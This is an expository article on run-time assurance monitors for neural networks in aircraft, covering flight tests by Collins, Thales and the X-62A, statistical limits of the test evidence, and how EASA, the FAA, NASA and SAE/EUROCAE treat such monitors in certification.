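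Software continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" uses it to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The command depends on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² and pointing 5 degrees off course needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. At 5 m/s it needs 6.25 metres and drifts about half a metre. Slowing down therefore increases the margin at once, and gives the network time to recover. A fourth monitor, which estimates whether the image resembles the training data, helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

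To test the system, the team deliberately trained bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft within its limits. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the research paper on the demonstration, also concludes that the architecture maintained safety despite the network's defects. The developers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matched them.

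The proof does not cover the estimates themselves. If the edge detector follows a seam in the concrete instead of the painted line, it can pass that error to the GPS estimate when it corrects the position, and two monitors will then give the same wrong answer. More fundamentally, Cofer questions whether monitors and backups can always be easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can be, partly because the aircraft can nearly always stop.

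### A collision-avoidance network in the air

Collins later worked with Boeing on a harder case, in which the aircraft could not stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft and a second aircraft that acted as the intruder. When the detect-and-avoid system raised an alert, a neural network computed a path around the intruder, and a conventional backup planner computed another. The assured software predicted where both aircraft would go under each path, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and selected a path.

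The tests covered several encounter angles, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Cofer's presentation gives no count of encounters or missed failures. The network, the backup planner and the monitor all depend on knowing the intruder's position, so a false ADS-B report could make a dangerous plan look safe.

The team also used Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks, to examine the network on the ground. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the intruder, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Testers can now fly that encounter to see whether the monitor rejects the plan. Because this defect emerged from training, the test would show more than one with a planted defect, which shows only that the monitor catches a failure someone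 thought of.

### Thales's drone with two computers

Thales uses the same division of labour on the UAS100, a long-range surveillance drone. One of its missions is to follow a car, so nobody can plan the route before take-off. According to Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation*, a neural network chooses the path by taking in the current positions once a second and returning a direction and a radius of curvature. Thales trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software earns rewards for good results.

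The network runs on a fast computer with modest reliability. A second, slower computer with a high design assurance level rejects any proposed path that the drone could not fly or that conflicts with a database of obstacles. The fast computer also produces contingency paths, and the high-assurance computer always holds a database of them for ending the flight safely.

Baptiste Lefevre, who leads Thales's technical work on autonomy, said that the integrity of an AI system is below 99%, while the probability of a catastrophic failure on this drone should be 1 in 10 million or less. He did not define "integrity". If it means that one path in 100 is bad, a network run once a second produces 36 bad paths an hour. If all of them were dangerous and the target applied per flight hour, the second computer could miss no more than 1 in 360 million bad paths. The real requirement is looser, because many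 bad paths would only make the drone lose sight of the car. The check is also exact where the database is correct, so much of the risk comes from obstacles missing from the database.

Flights in Canada included following a car and detecting and avoiding power lines. Thales says its Canadian trials took place in late 2023 and were the first to combine certified avionics with AI. Its published accounts describe successful demonstrations but give no rates for rejected paths or missed hazards.

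The drone has since obtained a form of approval called a Design Verification Report, which is EASA's assessment of a drone's design for a given kind of operation. The report alone does not establish that EASA has accepted the neural network's role in choosing the path. Thales' *UAS100 long-range drone system boosted by EASA Design Verification Report milestone* describes a plan that starts at SAIL III, the third of six levels on a European scale for the risk of drone operations, and moves to levels IV and VI.

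### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, was the first fighter in this group to be controlled directly by learned agents, which are trained programs that choose manoeuvres. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Singletary and colleagues later flew their safety filter on the same aircraft.

The main protection was the aircraft's "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that engineers proved them in the late 1990s, before the agents existed, and that the 2022 upgrade for machine learning left them unchanged. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and then hands it to a safety pilot, so the pilot does not have to take over at the most dangerous moment. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's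 chief test pilot, said that things still look bad just after a trip and then slowly improve. He also said that every test was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

Tests with learned agents took place in December 2022 and April 2023. DARPA (2023) reports that the first flights, which used simulated opponents and weapons, produced no major issues but some differences from the results in simulation. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the X-62A spent two weeks in September 2023 flying against a piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have little chance to correct a late wrong turn.

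The agents had learned to win in simulations that did not penalize overloading the aircraft's structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added structural limits before the real flights. They could write down this gap in the ODD or training once they had noticed it. The same article quotes a programme official as saying that pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights before the dogfights.

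That is encouraging evidence about the agents, but not much evidence about the trips. Flights in which a monitor never acts don't show that it would act in time, and a pilot's decision to take over is different from an automatic trip. The older trips did let the developers change the agents quickly. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This resembles ASTM's aim of updating an unassured function without changing its protection, although one military research aircraft with a safety pilot is a much easier setting than a certified fleet.

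### Other flights, and the newest ones

Checks on an AI computer's commands had already been tested in flight on a smaller scale. SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018) describes a three-day test of an "autonomy watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University, which sat between an AI computer and the autopilot of a hand-launched drone. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small drones as stand-ins for spacecraft, with neural networks trained to inspect another vehicle under run-time assurance. A failed recovery does less damage with a small drone in a controlled area than with a fighter, so these tests can take more risks.

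Aviation Week's *Advanced AI Agent Flies MQ-20A With Sensor Payload* describes a different use of limits, in training an agent. General Atomics coded the boundaries of the permitted flight envelope and trained the agent to find the best way to an objective within them. The company then flew the agent on a jet-powered drone for 30 minutes. Such limits can make violations rarer, but they don't replace a monitor that can override the agent in flight.

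An assessor cannot use the newest military flights as evidence about monitor coverage without knowing which functions were learned and what could override them. After integration work in 2024, Shield AI used its Hivemind software to fly two BQM-177A target drones for the US Navy on 5 August. Janes reports that the flights demonstrated the transfer of control and had been cleared through the Navy's safety and airworthiness process. Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A* describes Collins software flying an uncrewed fighter. Describing a flight as autonomous does not establish that it used learned components, because the term also covers conventional software, and a flight clearance applies only to a particular test.

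### What the published counts can support

The 95% rule for failure-free flight hours also applies to separate trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*, or slightly less when *n* is small. The rule gives the following limits for the published figures.

| Published result | Failure rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1,670 Auto GCAS pull-ups without a failure | 1 pull-up in about 560 |
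| 11 aircraft saved, assuming that a working Auto GCAS missed no danger | 24% of dangers missed |
| 21 X-62A flights, assuming that no pilot had to take control | 13% of flights |

The true rates may be much better. Auto GCAS has flown many more hours than these counts include, and the pull-ups are evidence that its recovery works. But they were mostly planned tests of a known danger with a known response. To show that recovery fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 successful pull-ups, 18 times as many. The light-aircraft version of EVAA flew for 61.3 hours, and those flights revealed software deficiencies, so they are not a failure-free record.

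The evidence for the learned systems is also limited because their developers chose the test scenarios and often the defects. The Collins tests show that the monitors can catch a network trained at the wrong time of day. They do not show what share of all dangerous network failures the monitors would catch, because nobody knows how often each kind of failure would occur in service. Repeating the same demonstration would make its result more certain but would not establish that share.

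Thales's design could provide better evidence because it produces a new path every second. At 36 bad paths an hour, about 8,300 flight hours would supply 300,000 of them. If another system could identify every bad path afterwards, and the high-assurance computer had caught them all, that would support a miss rate no higher than 1 in 100,000. Neighbouring paths are alike, so more hours would be needed in practice. Even then, up to 0.00036 bad paths an hour could go undetected, which is 3,600 times the target of 1 in 10 million. To meet the target, Thales would also have to show that most bad paths are harmless, or that the checks and the obstacle database leave almost nothing out.

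## What regulators and standards bodies accept

Before a learned component can enter service, the regulator has to agree that the evidence for it satisfies the rules. A method the regulator accepts for showing this is called a "means of compliance". EASA has published guidance and proposals for learned components but has not finished turning them into aviation rules. The FAA has set out principles. Both also look to standards that industry committees are still writing, so a developer has to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence for each project.

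### Rules, proposals and guidance in Europe

The ordinary certification rules, including the limits on failure probabilities, still apply to an aircraft with a learned component. The EU's AI Act, a general law that came into force on 1 August 2024, adds obligations in stages. It applies to aviation through an amendment to the regulation that governs EASA, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators.

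While EASA writes aviation rules for AI, it can use special conditions, which add requirements for novel designs that existing rules do not fully cover. In April 2022, EASA issued a special condition tied to the rules for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, because developers had proposed neural networks in certification projects. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning. The concept paper is only guidance, but its objectives become binding on a project to which EASA applies the condition. EASA has since said that it is applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

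EASA sorts AI into levels by the role it leaves to people. At Level 1, AI supports a person's decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

A formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers the same two levels for data-driven AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, was also still to come. It will apply the general standards to individual areas of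 aviation, so a designer of an airliner cannot tell from the first proposal alone which certification requirements will change. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides presented by Waller, shows this phase of the work running until 2027.

| Document | Position in autumn 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In force, with duties that start in stages | Binding EU law |
| Special condition on machine learning | Final since April 2022 | Binding on a project to which EASA applies it |
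| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's response to comments pending on 10 September | Proposal |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comment period ended on 12 August | Draft guidance |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active | Voluntary standard |
| ARP6983/ED-324, on developing machine learning | Draft | None yet; voluntary once published |

### Learning assurance

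EASA's main answer to the problem of untraceable weights is "learning assurance". In an early explanation quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA proposed shifting the assurance process towards the data and the learning. The developer has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model performs adequately on data it has not seen.

For the toy runway detector, the developer would start from the operational design domain (ODD) and check that the pictures cover it, including snow if the ODD allows snow. After training the detector, the developer would test it on pictures held back from training, then install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again there. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes this as two V-shaped processes side by side, one for the data and the learning and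 one for the implementation.

According to the same post, EASA treats the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can show that an output occurred under conditions the evidence covers, even without being able to trace it to a particular requirement. A monitor that checks in flight whether the system is within its ODD therefore directly supports the learning evidence.

The size of the test set matters less than its contents. If the detector classifies 30,000 independent test pictures correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 on pictures of the same kind. Suppose 1% of the pictures in service show snow, the test set had none, and the detector is wrong on every picture with snow. The true error rate in service is then at least 1 in 100, a hundred times that limit. Further tests on the same kind of pictures would lower the calculated limit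 without changing the true rate.

### Whether a monitor can replace missing evidence

EASA expects that some developers will be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability (making a model's behaviour understandable to those who need to understand it). Issue 02 of its guidance deals with the remaining risk in a block called "AI safety risk mitigation".

After planning all the other assurance work, the developer must decide whether the model needs a further layer of protection. The factors EASA lists are how far the evidence covers the two sets of objectives, any experience in service, the AI level, and how critical the component is. Greater autonomy or criticality makes an extra layer more likely to be necessary. EASA first suggests monitoring the component's output, making the system harmless if the output is wrong, and recovering through a traditional backup,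 which is run-time assurance under another name. It also suggests letting the user switch the function off. The safety assessment has to include the extra layer and may require it to be independent of the learned component.

A monitor can therefore make up for part of the missing evidence about a model, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, the information-security analysis or the ethics assessment. For example, if a developer cannot explain why a runway detector performs worse on certain surfaces, comparing its output with another position source could help control the risk. The developer still has to work out how a false runway position could affect the aircraft.

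EASA asks for mitigation in proportion to the "residual risk/unknown", but does not limit how much evidence may be missing. That proportion is difficult to judge because a developer who lacks evidence about a model often cannot measure how dangerous the gap is.

Under its current guidance, EASA will at first accept only learned components with no items at assurance level A or B, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no means of compliance yet. EASA also says that developers should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the model.

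This second restriction could remove the main credit that developers hope to get from a monitor. Fenn and colleagues considered a level A function in which a level A monitor allows the network to be at level C. If that counts as reducing the level of an item inside the constituent, Issue 02 rules it out for now. A developer could argue that the monitor is outside the constituent and that the safety assessment assigned level C to the network from the start. The wording is ambiguous, so a developer planning such a function would need EASA's answer before choosing the architecture.

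EASA is more willing to let a check replace other evidence for software tools used on the ground. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, it says that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer checking a generated document has time to read all of it and can safely reject it, whereas a monitor in flight may have half a second, and rejecting the output can itself require a risky manoeuvre.

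Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports a different objection from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. A monitor improves control over a network but does not make the network easier to understand.

### NASA's conditions for trusting a monitor

NASA does not certify civil aircraft, but its research informs the FAA. The NASA paper *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives preliminary recommendations for what a run-time assurance scheme must satisfy before anyone relies on it. The scheme should be simpler than the function it monitors, and it should do no harm. Its developer has to derive the monitor's rules from the safety analysis and from requirements that experts in the field have validated, then trace the rules to the code and the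 code back to the rules.

Several of the recommendations are demanding, as systems described in earlier sections show.

| Recommendation | A case that would not meet it |
|---|---|
| The monitor works in all foreseeable operating conditions of the monitored function | A drone flies at 20 metres with a terrain monitor that works only above 30 |
| Conditions that make the monitored function fail do not disable the monitor | An F-16's power failure misled its pilot and disabled its ground-collision system |
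| The safety assessment covers hazards that the monitor itself creates | The A300's monitor blanked the pilots' displays during a stall |
| The recovery function is safe from any viable state once the monitor detects a violation | A go-around starts too low to keep the wheels off the ground |

Brat and Pai cite the same ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, as a successful use of run-time assurance. The F-16 crash happened four months after their report. Their assessment can still be right, because a system can save many pilots even if it shares a power supply with the instruments whose failure makes it necessary.

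One explanation they suggest is that a more critical function may justify a higher rate of false warnings. That is reasonable if a false warning only distracts the crew, but it can be wrong for an automatic takeover, because needless recoveries alone can use up the risk budget.

Brat and Pai are stricter than ASTM about whether a monitor can replace evidence about the function it monitors. They say that the monitor's assurance level must match the worst consequence it is meant to prevent and must not be lower than the function's. They also say that the function must still meet all of its own assurance obligations. ASTM's practice allows an unassured function that has not gone through the traditional development process.

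Brat and Pai argue that the safety case has to cover the whole system, including unforeseen interactions between the function and its monitor. Assuring the function adds a second layer of defence against those interactions. They also cite ASTM's advice against using run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed function. Without assurance objectives, they say, nobody has a basis for judging a design.

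A developer who could fully assure a neural network would have much less need for a monitor, so the recommendation, taken literally, leaves the original certification problem in place. Simple arithmetic still supports a weaker version. If the monitor misses one dangerous failure in 1,000 and the target is one missed failure in 10 million hours, the component must fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. Evidence about the monitor cannot establish that rate, so the developer also needs evidence about the component, though not necessarily the traditional kind.

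Brat and Pai say that run-time assurance leaves some assurance problems of machine learning unsolved, and cite Fenn and colleagues in support. Ganesh Pai co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent opinions. The recommendations contain no failure rates or test quantities. Brat and Pai list further gaps, including schemes with several levels of monitors and complicated switching rules that could defeat the monitoring.

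### The FAA and the status of ASTM's practice

In its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance (2024), the FAA favours working within existing safety requirements, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on standards that industry and regulators develop together. The roadmap is a plan, so following it does not show compliance with a certification rule.

A voluntary standard can become a means of compliance if the regulator accepts it, according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. FAA staff encouraged the work on F3269 and contributed a design, but this does not amount to acceptance, and the agency may still ask for more evidence on a particular aircraft. A developer who wants to use F3269 should therefore settle its status with the FAA at the start of the project. Brat and Pai likewise leave it to applicants and regulators to determine together whether a technique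 meets the safety intent of the rules.

### ARP6983/ED-324 and the ML constituent

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the statement of concerns in 2021 is now drafting the standard meant to resolve them, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at an FAA meeting in August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so the target has slipped by at least six months.

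The draft is organized around the "ML constituent", a concept EASA introduced. A constituent contains one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them, and the developer treats it as a single entity for assurance. It can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one piece. The new standard applies to the constituent, while DO-178C and its hardware counterpart still apply to conventional parts.

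The presentation does not discuss run-time monitors, but its definition would normally place a safety monitor outside the constituent, because the model can run without it. For a runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the software that crops its images. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function would be conventional items under existing standards. This suits the architecture in F3269 well, because its assured parts can be developed without a new standard.

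It would be harder to decide whether the constituent should include the monitor that Dario and colleagues built from a detector's internal values, because the monitor's limits come from training data. Leaving it out would mean that learning assurance's data checks don't cover those limits, but including it would make it harder to present the monitor as independent of the network.

The first issue of the draft standard covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. For aircraft, it stops at level C, as EASA's guidance does. For air traffic systems, it extends to two levels of ground software, AL 3 and SWAL 2, that EASA's guidance initially excludes, so EASA may not accept an application even if the developer follows the standard.

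It is also unclear whether a monitor can bring a network within the level C limit. According to the presentation, developers cannot use the standard if the functional hazard assessment leads to an item level above C. But that assessment classifies a function by the effects of its failure, while an item's level also depends on the architecture chosen later. A network for automatic landing, where a failure could be catastrophic, would be excluded even with a monitor if the limit applies to the function, but a monitor could bring the network within the limit if it applies to items.

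The presentation also states that a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is in tension with its statement on the same page that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that finds 99% of airport signs can meet its requirement and still misread the next sign. Once the committee accepts such a detector as correct, somebody has to handle the remaining 1% at system level, where a monitor belongs.

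### Reinforcement learning and aircraft without a pilot

Neither the first issue of the standard nor Issue 02 would have been enough for the most ambitious systems already flown. Thales trained its drone's path-finding network by reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE does not expect its gap analysis for that technique until June 2027. EASA (2026) included reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, along with Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

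A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training experience in a simulator, so a reviewer has no fixed set of labelled pictures to check. The reviewer instead needs to know whether the simulated situations are realistic and whether the reward matches the safety requirements. The X-62A's agents showed why the reward needs checking, since their training in simulation had not penalized overloading the aircraft's structure.

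At Level 3, monitoring replaces part of the pilot's role. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 describes two arrangements. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only after the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system emulates a watchful human, which closely resembles a safety monitor. Remote oversight also depends on a monitor, because the person won't know about a failure that causes no alert.

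The post also describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for AI that makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. This would relax Issue 02's ban on reductions, but the reduction would be based on the function's benefit, not on having a monitor. It might help a learned traffic warning on light aircraft that have no such warning today. The post is one reader's summary of a draft that was then open for comment, so it shows a possible direction, not what EASA accepts.

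### Monitoring after entry into service

EASA asks for software that checks a model's inputs and outputs in flight. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that EASA's early framework placed real-time checks of the operational design domain (ODD) under explainability, separately from risk mitigation. An ODD monitor was therefore part of the ordinary evidence for a model, whether or not the model also needed a backup.

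Over months and years, the organization responsible for the system must carry out a "continuous safety assessment", in which it collects data from operations, looks for trends that might reduce safety margins, and corrects the problems it finds. Brat and Pai similarly recommend recording the monitor's data for later analysis.

In-service monitoring is good at detecting changes in common events but poor at confirming the claims about rare ones on which the approval depended. For example, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 300,000 hours annually. If spurious takeovers occur once in 1,000 hours, the operator can expect 300 a year, with a random variation of about 17. A rise to 360 would stand out clearly and might show that a camera is ageing or that airports have changed their markings. But if undetected dangerous failures occur once in 10 million hours, the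 operator can expect only 0.03 a year, so years without one would be little evidence that the system meets its target.

EASA also wants the system to diagnose a failure, inform the user about its nature and effects, and propose a solution. A monitor can meet part of this by reporting which limit the component was about to exceed. It usually cannot explain why the network was wrong, and the crew may need to know whether the same error will recur on the next approach.

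### Retraining an approved model

Developers will naturally want to retrain a model when in-service data show a weakness. ASTM's 2021 edition is meant to let them do this with little change to the approval. The European guidance does not yet offer such a route. Issue 02 says only that changes to an approved design involving AI may need new classification criteria.

European rules classify design changes as minor or major. An approved design organization can normally approve a minor change itself, while a major change goes to EASA. Suppose a developer adds 2,000 pictures of wet runways to the training set and retrains the detector. The code, the ODD and the monitor stay the same, but the new weights could change any of the detector's answers. Counting changed lines of code would not capture this, so a useful criterion would have to consider how the model's behaviour changed.

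Retraining the model can make the system less safe even if the monitor is unchanged and still works as its developer verified. Suppose the original model caused one spurious takeover in 1,000 hours and the recovery function failed once in 10,000 uses. Together, these would cause one dangerous event in 10 million hours. If the retrained model is more accurate on average but flies closer to the monitor's limits, spurious takeovers might rise to one in 100 hours. Dangerous events from this cause would then be ten times as frequent, at one in a million hours.

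The European guidance and Brat and Pai both require evidence about the model, so keeping the same monitor would not be enough to let a developer install any new model behind it. More realistically, the developer could keep the evidence for the monitor, switch and recovery function, provided their assumptions still hold, then repeat the learning assurance for the new weights and measure the takeover rate again. That could save much of the cost of recertification, but the regulator would have to agree beforehand which changes qualify.

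### Approvals so far

EASA's documents establish that learned components have entered certification projects, but not that any have been approved for service. The 2022 special condition does not name the projects that prompted it. Among the systems tested in flight, the Thales UAS100 has come closest to civil approval, but its Design Verification Report does not establish whether EASA accepted the neural network's role. Applicants following Issue 02 could not seek approval for a learned component at level A or B.

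Hilderman expected limited, monitored AI in aircraft between 2022 and 2024, and deep learning only after 2025. Regulators did begin with bounded systems, as he predicted, but deep learning was the first technology to reach them. Developers had proposed deep networks for certification by April 2022, before EASA had written any rules for them. His schedule also required general European rules, which were still unfinished in September 2026.
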